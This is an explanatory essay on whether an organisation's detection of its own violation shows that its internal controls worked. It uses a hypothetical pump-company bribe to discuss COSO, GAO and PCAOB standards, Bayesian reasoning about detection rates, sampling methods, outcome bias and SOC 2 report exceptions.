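# Whether detecting a violation shows that an internal control functioned

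## What controls are for, and two ways to read a caught violation

An internal control is a procedure that an organisation uses to keep its conduct or records in line with a rule. Examples include a second signature on large payments and a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement. Auditors, prosecutors, judges and regulators sometimes have to decide whether such procedures work, usually because somebody has broken a rule. Sometimes the organisation finds the breach before any outsider does, which makes it a self-detected violation. Its managers can cite the finding as proof that the controls worked, while its critics can cite it as proof that they did not. Accountants and lawyers have long argued over such cases, and AI developers now face the same argument when they find that they broke their own rules in training or testing a model.

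A hypothetical company sells water pumps to city governments. On 3 March a sales manager submits a $48,000 invoice from a foreign consultant for "market research". A finance supervisor approves it because the amount fits the budget and the invoice matches a purchase order. The consultant keeps a share and gives the rest to a city official, who awards the company a contract. Every month an accountant from outside the sales department reviews the previous month's payments, and on 14 April she asks to see the research. There is none, and the sales manager admits the bribe, six weeks after the money left. The time between a violation and its discovery is called the detection lag.

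The company had two controls. The approval step was meant to stop payments that lacked a legitimate purpose, and it let this one through. The monthly review, which was meant to find bad payments that approval had missed, found it. Whether the control worked therefore depends on which control is meant and what the company wanted it to do. Even "the approval step failed" is ambiguous. If the written procedure told the supervisor only to match invoices against purchase orders, he followed it perfectly, and the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

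### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

The usual vocabulary for internal controls comes from *Internal Control — Integrated Framework*, which the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) first issued in 1992 and updated in 2013. COSO is a private body sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives.

COSO sorts controls by when they act. A preventive control, such as the approval step, aims to avoid an unintended event at the moment when it would first occur. A detective control aims to discover the event after the initial processing "but before the ultimate objective has concluded". COSO's examples of an objective concluding are the issue of financial reports and the end of a manufacturing process. The monthly review seems to be a detective control, but whether it meets this deadline depends on the objective.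 If the company's aim is accurate annual accounts, 14 April is early enough, since the accountants can still correct the entry for "market research" before they publish anything. If the aim is to pay no bribes, the review came too late, because the official had already taken the money.

*The Quaestor*, from the audit office of the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), defines the purpose of a detective control without a deadline, as identifying an adverse situation after the fact, and gives monthly account reconciliations as the example. Under the *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, a detective control must discover the event and correct it in time, and its effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction comes. The accountant's discovery is already a success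 by RIT's definition, but nobody can tell on 14 April whether the control meets GAO's, because the company has not yet done anything about the violation.

Some classifications add a third type, the corrective control, which repairs the damage or removes the weakness that allowed it. COSO does not separate it out, and treats the action someone takes to avoid or correct the event as the critical part of both preventive and detective controls. A review that only produces a list of suspicious payments is therefore an incomplete control.

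Whether a check is preventive or detective depends on how an organisation uses it. GAO points out that agencies can often run the same activity either way. For example, comparing a claimant's details with a government database is preventive before the payment and detective after it. If the pump company's accountant had asked for the research report on 2 March, her request would have been a preventive control.

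A control also covers only what its designers meant it to cover. COSO's example is a check that matches the address on a sales order to a file of known customers. This helps keep orders accurate, but it cannot reveal that an order is missing. For that, the company would need another control, such as numbering the orders and looking for gaps. COSO also considers how precise a control is. A manager who reviews every purchase above $1 million limits the size of the possible error but does not check smaller purchases. If the pump company reviewed only payments above $50,000, its review could work flawlessly for years without ever examining a $48,000 bribe.

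### Reasonable, not absolute, assurance

COSO defines internal control as a process that provides "reasonable assurance" that an organisation will achieve its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance with the law. COSO says assurance cannot be absolute because people judge badly and make simple errors, outside events intervene, managers override controls, and two or more people can collude to get round them. Dividing a task between employees, so that no one person can both create and approve a payment, makes fraud harder but does not rule it out. At the pump company, for example, the sales manager and the supervisor could have colluded and split the money.

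One violation therefore does not show that a company's controls were ineffective. COSO accepts that "even an effective system of internal control may experience failures". But this does not excuse frequent failures, because COSO adds that reasonable assurance does not mean that systems will frequently fail. Neither COSO nor GAO gives a number for "frequently". COSO requires that the system reduce the risk of missing an objective to "an acceptable level", and largely leaves managers and directors to judge what is acceptable, within the limits set by laws and regulations.

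COSO also judges effectiveness for the system as a whole. Each component, such as risk assessment, control activities or monitoring, must be "present", meaning that it exists in the system's design, and "functioning", meaning that it continues to exist in the system's daily conduct. The components must also operate together. A reviewer who catches one bribe shows that part of the system worked on one occasion.

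### What can happen to a violation

The bribe at the pump company could have gone several ways.

| Fate of the bribe | How it might happen | Preventive control (approval) | Detective control (checks after payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The supervisor asks for the research report and refuses to pay | Passed | Not needed |
| Found at once | A same-day check flags the payment and the bank recalls it | Failed | Passed |
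| Found late | The monthly review finds it after six weeks | Failed | Passed as a search; passed as protection only if there was still harm to limit |
| Found by an outsider | Police investigating the official trace the money to the company | Failed | Failed |
| Never found | Nobody asks about the research | Failed | Failed |

Prevention succeeds only if the supervisor blocks the payment. A manager who says "our controls caught it" is therefore also admitting, perhaps without noticing, that something else let the violation through. The exception is when an organisation cannot put a preventive control in place. GAO then expects it to strengthen and speed up its detective controls, and a finding does not show that an earlier safeguard failed, because there was none.

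A company's detective controls can work even when the information comes from outside. GAO counts the handling of whistleblower hotline reports among detective controls, and it expects hotlines to be open to people outside the organisation. Suppose a rival consultant learns of the bribe. The company's detective control has worked if he rings its hotline and the company acts, but it has failed if he rings the police instead. A control can also fail after someone inside the company finds the violation. If the accountant flags the payment on 14 April but the finance director ignores her note, the control has failed by GAO's standard of timely correction.

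An undetected bribe leaves the company's books looking just as they would if nobody had paid one. Managers can count the violations they detect but not those they miss, which is the main reason a single detection proves less than it seems to.

### The finding as success

The argument for reading a caught violation as a success can start from COSO's concession that no system always does what its designers intended. A company that makes thousands of payments a month will eventually approve a bad one, and it runs a monthly review for that reason. When the review finds a bribe, it has done what it was meant to do. Calling that a failure means demanding absolute assurance, which COSO and GAO both say is impossible.

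If two companies with identical approval steps paid the same bribe on the same day, and only one ever found it, there would be no sensible reason to think worse of the one that did. Yet a rule that treats every finding as a failure would count against that company alone. Finding a violation early also limits the damage. *Determining Whether Your Corporate Compliance Program is “Good Enough”* (2022), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, makes this case for a culture in which employees raise concerns, because misconduct then comes to light before it grows. American prosecutors accept a version of the argument. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they may give credit to a well-targeted programme even if it failed to prevent an infraction.

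Companies tend to claim more than this argument establishes. It shows that the review worked but not that the approval step did, and the claim that "our controls worked" covers both.

### The finding as failure

The opposing argument starts from the law, which forbids paying bribes whether or not anyone notices them. By 14 April the official had the money and the company had the contract. The accountant's discovery made the company aware of the bribe but did not undo it.

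COSO's framework supports this more than one might expect, because what an effective system delivers depends on the kind of objective. Some operational aims, such as a sales target, lie partly outside a company's control, and for these the system may be able to ensure only that managers and the board are "made aware, in a timely manner" of progress. For legal rules, an effective system provides reasonable assurance that the organisation complies. A company that promptly learns of each bribe it pays is still not complying. GAO similarly has managers consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and detective controls second. Its 2025 revision of the standards put more emphasis on prevention.

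Praising companies for finding violations can also reward them for weakening their controls. If two companies run equally good reviews and one abolishes its approval step, that company will pay more bribes and its review will find more of them. It would then appear to have improved if judged by the number of violations it caught.

Critics of compliance programmes (the policies, training, hotlines and checks with which companies try to keep their staff within the law) often judge them by outcomes. Brooks (2016), in *Corporate Compliance Programs*, describes detractors who cite continuing prosecutions and civil suits as evidence that the programmes do not work, and places the truth somewhere between their view and that of the enthusiasts. The detractors' evidence is weak on its own because a count of prosecutions leaves out the violations that a programme stopped. A count of caught violations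 has a similar flaw, since it leaves out those the programme missed.

Treating every finding as a failure is also self-defeating if taken to its limit. Detective controls produce findings only when something has gone wrong, so if every finding counts against the company, these controls can never count in its favour, and a company that never looks for violations would have the cleanest record. A more defensible version of this view is that a finding shows a failure of prevention but leaves open whether other controls worked.

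Both readings persist partly because there is no settled view of what "effective" requires. Soltes (2018) found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* that firms, prosecutors, courts and regulators agree little on what makes a compliance programme effective, even though large reductions in fines can depend on the answer.

### What the choice turns on

The facts of a particular case can strongly favour one reading. The most important are who found the violation, how quickly, whether by design or by luck, whether it had happened before, and what the organisation did next.

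At the pump company, an employee with no stake in the sale found the violation. COSO recommends a similar arrangement where a company cannot separate duties. If salespeople can change prices, for example, staff unconnected with sales should periodically check the changes. This guards against management override, in which a senior person sets a control aside for a bad purpose. If the sales manager's own superior had run the review, finding a violation would still be welcome, but a month without findings would be very weak evidence of compliance. If the bribe had come to light because the sales manager confessed unprompted, its discovery would not show that either control had worked.

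Six weeks is about how long a monthly review can take to catch a payment. The accountant reached the March payments in mid-April and found the bribe on her first pass. If the bribe had surfaced only in November, the April review would have examined the payment and cleared it, and a later discovery inside the company would count against the review. The length of the delay is only a rough guide to the harm, however. If the company had delivered no pumps by 14 April, it could still withdraw from the contract. If the pumps had already been installed and paid for, the same delay would have done much more harm.

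Luck is harder to judge from outside. If the procedure requires the accountant to ask every new foreign consultant for evidence of the work done, the next bribe of this sort will probably prompt the same question. If instead she caught the bribe because she happened to know that the consultant was the official's brother-in-law, the procedure contributed nothing, and she would miss a bribe paid through a consultant whose family she does not know. The company's announcement would read the same in both cases, and the company can learn which one occurred only by testing its review. *Testing Compliance* (2020) concludes that a compliance programme without rigorous validation amounts to no more than a hope of protection.

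A first bribe in ten years is easily consistent with reasonable assurance, but a third in two years, through the same approval step and the same sort of consultant, is not, even if the accountant found each one promptly. By then, the bribes caught in review show that the approval step has failed repeatedly, and managers who knew this and left the step unchanged have also failed.

This is why the company's response to the discovery matters so much. GAO distinguishes correcting the event from correcting the deficiency in the process that led to it. The pump company could correct the event by dismissing the sales manager, giving up the contract and reporting the bribe to the authorities, but its supervisor would still be approving any invoice that matched a purchase order. Until somebody changes that instruction, the next consultant's invoice will go through the same way, and the company will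 again depend on the accountant to notice.

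## What a detection proves, and how to measure what was missed

The pump company's managers know about one bribe. They do not know how many bribes the company paid, or what share of them the monthly review found. That share is the detection rate, and it links the other two numbers:

detections = violations × detection rate

Managers would expect one detection if the company paid one bribe and its review caught every bribe, but also if it paid ten and the review caught one in ten. Changes in the count over time are ambiguous too. Suppose the review finds 4 improper payments one year and 8 the next. The number of improper payments may have doubled from 8 to 16, with the review finding half of them each year. Or there may have been 16 in both years, while the review improved from finding a quarter to finding half. Any count that depends on somebody noticing or reporting, such as calls to a hotline,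 has this problem.

### Reported errors in eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, ran into the problem while studying drug errors in hospitals. Her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which Psych Safety summarises under the same title, opens with an evening nurse who found a heart-surgery patient receiving lidocaine instead of heparin, a blood thinner. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient between the prescription and the nurse's discovery.

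Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer errors. The study covered eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 returned a questionnaire about their unit and its leadership. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

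The error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and it was higher in the units whose staff rated their leaders more highly. Its rank correlation was 0.74 with the nurse manager's coaching, 0.76 with the unit's perceived performance, and 0.74 with the quality of the unit's working relationships. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Ranking the units by openness also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by error rate, with one unit out of place.

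Edmondson concluded that the count reflected both the errors staff made and their willingness to report them. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, she recalls thinking that good teams perhaps "don't make more mistakes, maybe they report more". The atmosphere in the units makes this plausible. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units who, after a mistake, "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, nurse managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

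The best evidence for her reading comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Among errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. Among errors that also turned up in the charts, where the investigators depended less on anyone's willingness to speak, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with either a fairly strong relationship or none. The correlation for a direct score of willingness to report was 0.55, which was also not significant.

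Differences in reporting probably do not explain the whole spread either. The highest error rate was about ten times the lowest, so if staff in those two units had made errors equally often, the investigators could have learned of at most about a tenth of the errors in the unit with the lowest rate, even if they learned of every error in the other. Edmondson accepts that her data cannot separate actual errors from detected ones, and that whether the open units made fewer is speculation. A hospital director who ranked the units by error count would still have run a serious risk of rewarding those where nurses kept quiet about errors.

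### How much one detection should change an observer's mind

An observer who cannot see the missed violations can still estimate how likely the visible record would be if the controls were strong and if they were weak. Bayes' rule uses these two likelihoods to update the probability that the controls are strong. If strong controls would produce the record more often than weak ones would, the record is evidence for strong controls, and the ratio of the likelihoods determines how much the observer should change her mind.

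Suppose a regulator thinks a company is equally likely to have strong or weak controls. With strong controls, the approval step lets through an average of 2 violations a year, and a later review finds 80% of them. With weak controls, 10 get through and the review finds 20%. Strong controls lead to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 detections a year, and weak ones to 10 × 0.2 = 2. These counts are nearly the same, although strong controls miss 0.4 violations a year and weak ones miss 8.

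The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If the average count is m, the chance of seeing exactly n events is mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ / n!, where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (and equals 1 when n is 0). For one detection in a year this gives:

- strong controls: 1.6 × e^(−1.6) = 0.323
- weak controls: 2 × e^(−2) = 0.271

Since the regulator began with even odds, finding one violation raises her probability that the controls are strong from 50% to 0.323 / (0.323 + 0.271), or about 54%. Had the company found nothing, the two figures would have been e^(−1.6) = 0.202 and e^(−2) = 0.135, and the probability would have risen to 0.202 / (0.202 + 0.135), or about 60%. With these numbers, a year without findings is slightly better evidence of strong controls than a year with one, though both are weak evidence.

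Discoveries by outsiders are far more informative. Suppose police, journalists and customers together find a quarter of the violations the company misses. They will then find an average of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 violations a year if the controls are strong and 8 × 0.25 = 2 if they are weak. The chance that outsiders find nothing in a year is e^(−0.1) = 0.905 with strong controls and e^(−2) = 0.135 with weak ones. If the review finds each violation independently of the others, the number it finds and the number it misses are independent in this model, so the regulator can multiply the probabilities. The probability of one internal detection and no outside discovery is 0.323 × 0.905 = 0.292 with strong controls and 0.271 × 0.135 = 0.037 with weak ones. The probability that the controls are strong is then 0.292 / (0.292 + 0.037), or about 89%.

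| The year's record | Its probability if controls are strong | Its probability if controls are weak | Resulting probability that controls are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One internal detection | 0.323 | 0.271 | 54% |
| No internal detections | 0.202 | 0.135 | 60% |
| Five internal detections | 0.018 | 0.036 | 33% |
| One internal detection, no outside discovery | 0.292 | 0.037 | 89% |
| One internal detection, one outside discovery | 0.029 | 0.073 | 29% |

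The internal catch adds only two percentage points to the regulator's estimate. If she knew only that outsiders had found nothing, she would already be at 87%, and learning of the catch brings her to 89%. A manager who announces that the company caught a violation itself is therefore offering the weaker evidence. The regulator learns much more by asking whether anyone else has found violations that the company missed.

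These figures depend on the assumed rates, and changing the rates can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 2 violations a year get past the approval step whether the controls are strong or weak, and the review finds 80% of them if the controls are strong and 20% if they are weak. One detection then gives a 55% probability that the controls are strong, almost the same as before. But a year without any detections gives only 23%, so a clean record is now fairly good evidence of weak controls, whereas under the earlier rates it was mild evidence of strong ones. To interpret a clean year, the observer therefore needs to know whether poor review tends to accompany poor prevention.

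The absence of outside discoveries is also informative only if outsiders are looking. If they find 1% of what the company misses instead of a quarter, the regulator's estimate of the chance that controls are strong falls from 89% to 56%. Bribery may be closer to the 1% case, because neither side wants to reveal it and the police may take years to get to it. The estimate also depends on her starting opinion. If she had initially thought strong controls only 20% likely, and outsiders found a quarter of what the company misses, one internal detection with no outside discovery would have raised her estimate to 67%.

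The Poisson model can fail because it treats violations as independent events, while real ones often come in clusters. If a sales manager pays twelve bribes through the same consultant, a single question from the accountant may expose all twelve, or all twelve may stay hidden. A company with such a manager could have several years with few findings and then many at once, without any change in its controls.

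### Planting known violations

Because the conclusion depends heavily on the detection and false-alarm rates, a company that wants credit for its controls has good reason to measure those rates. The most direct way is to plant violations and count how many the review finds. Suppose an internal auditor adds 20 invoices for imaginary services to the real ones, and the reviewers catch 15, a detection rate of about 75%. If they caught 6 real violations over the same period, the company can estimate that there were 6 / 0.75 = 8 in all and that the review missed 2.

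Twenty planted invoices give only a rough estimate of the rate, since 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Planting more would narrow the range, but the method would still depend on the assumption that planted violations are as hard to find as real ones.

Planted violations are often easier to catch than real ones. The auditor can plant only the kinds of fraud he has thought of, whereas a salesman who wants to pay a bribe may have spent months learning what the accountant checks. The salesman may also have an accomplice to vouch for the consultant, which a planted invoice normally lacks. If the reviewers catch 75% of the planted invoices but only 30% of the real violations, their 6 real findings imply 20 violations and 14 misses. A poor score on planted violations is more informative than a good one, because a review that misses easy cases is unlikely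 to do better on hard ones.

The test also fails if the reviewers know it is under way, because they will look harder than usual. And a company cannot plant every sort of violation. It can forge an invoice, but it cannot bribe a real official to find out whether anyone notices.

### Comparing two independent reviews

The company can also have two people review the same records without seeing each other's work, and count the violations that both find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

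Suppose the accountant finds 20 violations, a colleague finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The colleague found 6 of the accountant's 20, which suggests that he finds about 30% of all violations. If his 15 findings are 30% of the total, the total is 15 / 0.3 = 50. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 6. Together they found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different violations, so they missed about 21.

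This method needs no planted cases, and it estimates the number of violations that nobody has found. But the estimate is sensitive to the size of the overlap. With 5 violations in common it would be 60, and with 8 about 38.

The reviewers must also be independent, meaning that one reviewer's finding a violation doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Two accountants with the same training will tend to notice the same obvious problems, which makes their overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low. If they informally divide the work, with one concentrating on consultants and the other on travel expenses, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

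The estimate does not count violations that neither reviewer could ever find. If the company had another 30 bribes that left no trace in the records, the two reviewers would still find 20 and 15 with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 50 when the true total was 80. False alarms make the estimate too high. If 4 of the accountant's findings that her colleague did not share turn out to be legitimate payments, the estimate drops to 16 × 15 / 6 = 40.

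Outsiders can replace one of the reviewers. If police and customers have brought 5 violations to light over the years, and the company had already found 4 of them, according to its files, its detection rate is about 80%. This estimate takes very little work, but 5 cases are a very small sample. It is also likely to be too high if outsiders mostly discover blatant violations, which the company would find easily too.

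### Rechecking a random sample

The third method is to re-examine cases that the review has already cleared. Suppose the review cleared 5,000 payments last year and caught 12 bad ones. An investigator picks 200 of the cleared payments at random and checks each one thoroughly, telephoning the supplier and asking to see the work. She finds 2 that the review should have caught. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 50 among the 5,000. By that estimate, the review caught 12 of roughly 62 violations, a detection rate of about 19%.

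Because violations are rare, the range around such an estimate is wide. Two bad payments in a sample of 200 are consistent with about 6 to 180 in the full set, so the detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 67%. Finding no violations in a sample does not prove that there were none that year. If a random sample of n cases contains no violations, one can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 3/n. For a sample of 200 payments that is 1.5%, or as many as 75 missed violations among the 5,000. For a sample of 100 it is 3%.

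The investigator can learn more from the same amount of work by sampling riskier payments, such as those to new foreign consultants, more heavily and correcting for this when she estimates the total. She cannot pick the payments that look interesting, because the result would apply only to those payments and not to the whole year's. If she picked the largest, she might never look at a payment of $48,000.

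Her check must also be better than the original review. If the reviewers cleared the bribe because the invoice matched a purchase order, and she makes the same comparison, she will clear it again and report that the review missed nothing. Her sample can also include only recorded payments, so it will never include a bribe that a salesman paid in cash from his own commission.

### Judging a control by how one case ended

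People who judge a control seldom have estimates like these. They usually know how one case ended, and psychologists have found that this knowledge affects judgments even when it is irrelevant. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

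The students saw both versions of each case, spaced well apart, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Even so, they rated the successful version higher in 44% of the paired cases and the unsuccessful one higher in only 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had given better ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

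Another experiment, with 40 people, used gambles in which the raters knew all the odds. A person who turned down a sure $100 for an even chance of $200 got an average rating of 3.0 after winning and −8.9 after losing, on a scale from −30 to 30. The raters gave credit for luck even to people who took the sure $100, rating them 18.1 if the gamble would have lost and 12.4 if it would have won.

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Likewise, a regulator who knows nothing about the pump company's approval step learns something about it when a bribe gets past, as in the Bayesian example. If she has already measured the step and found that it stops 95% of bad payments, she learns very little from one bribe that gets through, and lowering her opinion of the step much because of it would be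 outcome bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when a physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Both gaps were larger than in the original, though the different design makes them hard to compare. Unlike the students, most of the new participants thought that outcomes *should* count, averaging above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". The 44 who thought otherwise still rated the successful decisions higher.

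The evidence is weaker for judgments about ethics, which matter when the event is a bribe. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance outcomes also change how ethical people think a decision was. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tried to reproduce one of their studies, but its main preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result.

### Near misses

A violation that a company catches in time resembles a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, although chance had helped to avert failure, and rated both significantly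 higher than the manager who failed.

A second set of experiments tested what people do next. In one, according to Dillon and Tinsley's published materials, all participants saw data on past failures, but only some read a final paragraph about the near misses. Overall, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt less at risk, though their estimates of the probability of failure had not necessarily fallen. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association, while the estimates come from applying rules.

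The effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes near misses that make people complacent from those that prompt them to act. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risks. Experience in the field does not seem to prevent this. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about flights that took off in doubtful weather and had different endings. The pilots judged the close calls much as they judged the safe flights.

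None of these participants judged a compliance control, so applying the results to one is an inference. The inference fits best where luck played a part in the discovery, as when the pump company's accountant happens to know the consultant's family. Managers who count such a catch as a success are likely to leave the review as it is. Leaders can make this mistake less common. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study finding that NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised a project's significance. A rise in recorded near misses at NASA could therefore mean that its leaders had begun to take safety more seriously.

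## How auditors grade a control after an error is found

Auditors regularly have to decide what an error in a company's accounts shows about its controls. For many American public companies, they give one opinion on the accounts and another on internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts reliable. For the second opinion, they follow *AS 2201*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard concerns misstatements, or errors in the accounts, so a control that finds a bribe in time for the company to record it correctly can pass.

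### Three grades of weakness

A control has a deficiency if its design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. It is a design deficiency if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would not work even when staff followed it exactly. It is an operating deficiency if staff do not follow a well-designed control, or if the person in charge of it lacks the authority or competence to run it. The pump company's approval step had a design deficiency. If the procedure had told the supervisor to ask for the research report and he had not asked, it would have been an operating deficiency.

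The auditor then grades the deficiency by its severity.

| Grade | Test | Whom the auditor informs |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Staff cannot prevent or detect some misstatements in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | The audit committee, a group of directors |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Management, the audit committee and, through the published opinion, shareholders |

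A misstatement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion, in which the auditor tells shareholders that the controls are not effective.

"Reasonable possibility" is a low threshold. The PCAOB takes the phrase from an accounting standard that classifies future events as probable, reasonably possible or remote, and an event in either of the first two categories meets the threshold. The auditor does not have to estimate the likelihood as a percentage.

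### What could have slipped through

Auditors grade the severity of a control deficiency by how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. According to the PCAOB, severity "does not depend on whether a misstatement actually has occurred", so an auditor who follows this rule avoids outcome bias.

Suppose a clerk at the pump company can change customers' balances without anyone checking, and the only known mistake is $900. The auditor considers how much money passes through those balances, say $60 million, and how easily someone could misuse the access, and she may well find a material weakness. If the clerk controlled only a $20,000 cash box, he could steal all of it without causing a material misstatement. However, the possible misstatement can be larger than the amount in the books. A company that records $1 million of unpaid bills can have overstated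 them by at most $1 million, but it could have left out another $10 million.

Several small deficiencies can add up to a material weakness if they affect the same account. A deficiency can also be less serious if another control makes up for it. The PCAOB calls this other control a compensating control, and it counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

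### The same $5 million error, found twice

Suppose the pump company's auditor regards any misstatement above $3 million as material. In February a clerk enters a $5 million sale twice, and the sales system accepts the duplicate although both entries have the same order number. In the first week of March an accountant compares February's sales with the shipping records, finds a sale without a shipment and reverses it. The company publishes correct quarterly accounts in May.

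The auditor starts with the sales system, which has a design deficiency. The system let through $5 million in a single entry, so on its own the deficiency could lead to a material misstatement. She then considers whether the monthly reconciliation compensates for it. The accountant investigates every difference above $100,000, a much lower threshold than necessary, before the company publishes anything. The auditor still has to test the reconciliation, perhaps by repeating it for several months, because catching one error does not show that the accountant does it properly every time. If the reconciliation passes, the sales system's deficiency is at most a significant deficiency, and the auditor can conclude that the company's controls are effective.

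Finding the error early also gives the company time to repair the system. The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a particular date, normally the financial year-end. If the company starts rejecting repeated order numbers in April, and the new check has run long enough to test, the auditor does not need to test the old version for that opinion.

This conclusion depends on details that the auditor cannot learn from the catch alone. If the accountant investigated only differences above $4 million, she would still have found the $5 million duplicate but would have missed one of $3.5 million. The reconciliation would then be too imprecise to compensate, and unless another control did, the auditor would have to report a material weakness, even though the company had caught the only known large error.

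The reconciliation must also be timely. If the accountant did it only once a year, she would find February's duplicate after the company had published the wrong figures in May. The definition of a material weakness covers quarterly accounts as well as annual ones, so finding the error in time for the annual accounts would not be enough. If the company then had to restate the May figures to correct a material error, the PCAOB would count the restatement as an indicator of a material weakness, even though the company found the error itself.

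Now suppose the clerk enters the duplicate in December, and the accountant reconciles that month's sales without noticing it. In February the auditor writes to customers to ask what they owe. One city replies that it owes $5 million, but the company's books show $10 million. The company corrects the entry before it publishes its annual accounts, so investors see accurate figures, just as they did when the accountant found the error.

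This time the auditor has an indicator of a material weakness, because she found a material misstatement in circumstances suggesting that the company's controls would have missed it. The accountant had already done the reconciliation, and there was no later check. Unless the auditor finds reason to think otherwise, she will issue an adverse opinion on the controls, though she may still give a clean opinion on the accounts.

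If she had found the duplicate on 2 January, before the accountant was due to reconcile December's sales, her discovery would have been much weaker evidence, because the accountant might have found it a week later. The auditor would have to test the reconciliation to find out.

### Why the auditor's discovery counts against the company

The PCAOB does not treat the auditor's work as part of the company's internal control. Managers must also confirm in writing that they did not rely on the auditor's procedures when they assessed their own controls. Otherwise, a company with a careless finance department and a diligent auditor could claim that its system worked because the auditor always found the errors before publication.

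An error the auditor finds is also stronger evidence of a weak control than one the company finds itself. The auditor examines only some transactions, so if she finds an error that the company's controls missed, there may be more in the rest. The regulator in the Bayesian example likewise learned more from an outside discovery than from an internal one.

An actual error counts against the company only as evidence of what its controls could miss, because severity does not depend on whether an error occurred. A weak control is just as weak in a year when the clerk makes no mistakes, although the weakness may be harder to notice. For the same reason, an auditor who finds no misstatements cannot conclude that a control is effective. She has to test the control directly, though the clean result can affect how much testing she does.

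Fraud by senior managers is an indicator of a material weakness whatever the amount, and the PCAOB makes no exception for fraud that the company itself uncovers. If the pump company's sales manager were senior enough, his false $48,000 invoice would be such an indicator, although it is far below the $3 million threshold. Even a small fraud by a senior manager is worrying because of the risk that management will override controls.

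### Exceptions in reports on service providers

A company that keeps its data on another firm's computers usually cannot inspect that firm's controls, so it may ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report instead. For this report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls over matters such as security, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 2 report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often by examining samples, and lists the exceptions, which are cases in which a control did not work as described.

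An exception does not necessarily affect the overall opinion. Audit firm Linford & Co's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions* describes an unqualified (clean) opinion in a report with exceptions as "quite common". Schellman, another audit firm, notes that an auditor could in theory find a great many exceptions and still give a clean opinion. The opinion becomes qualified, meaning favourable except for a stated problem, if the provider fails to meet one of its service commitments under the criteria. According to a third firm, I.S. Partners, a few samples with missing information for one control usually make no difference, and compensating controls can keep the opinion unqualified if they address the risk and meet the criteria.

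A hosting firm might promise to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. The auditor checks 25 departures and finds two accounts that stayed open for a week. If she also finds that the firm always cancelled remote access on each person's last day, the former employees could not have used the open accounts. She lists two exceptions and can still give an unqualified opinion. If the accounts were usable from anywhere, she would have to consider how often the firm closes accounts late. Her sample would give only a rough estimate, because two failures in 25 are consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from 1% to 26%.

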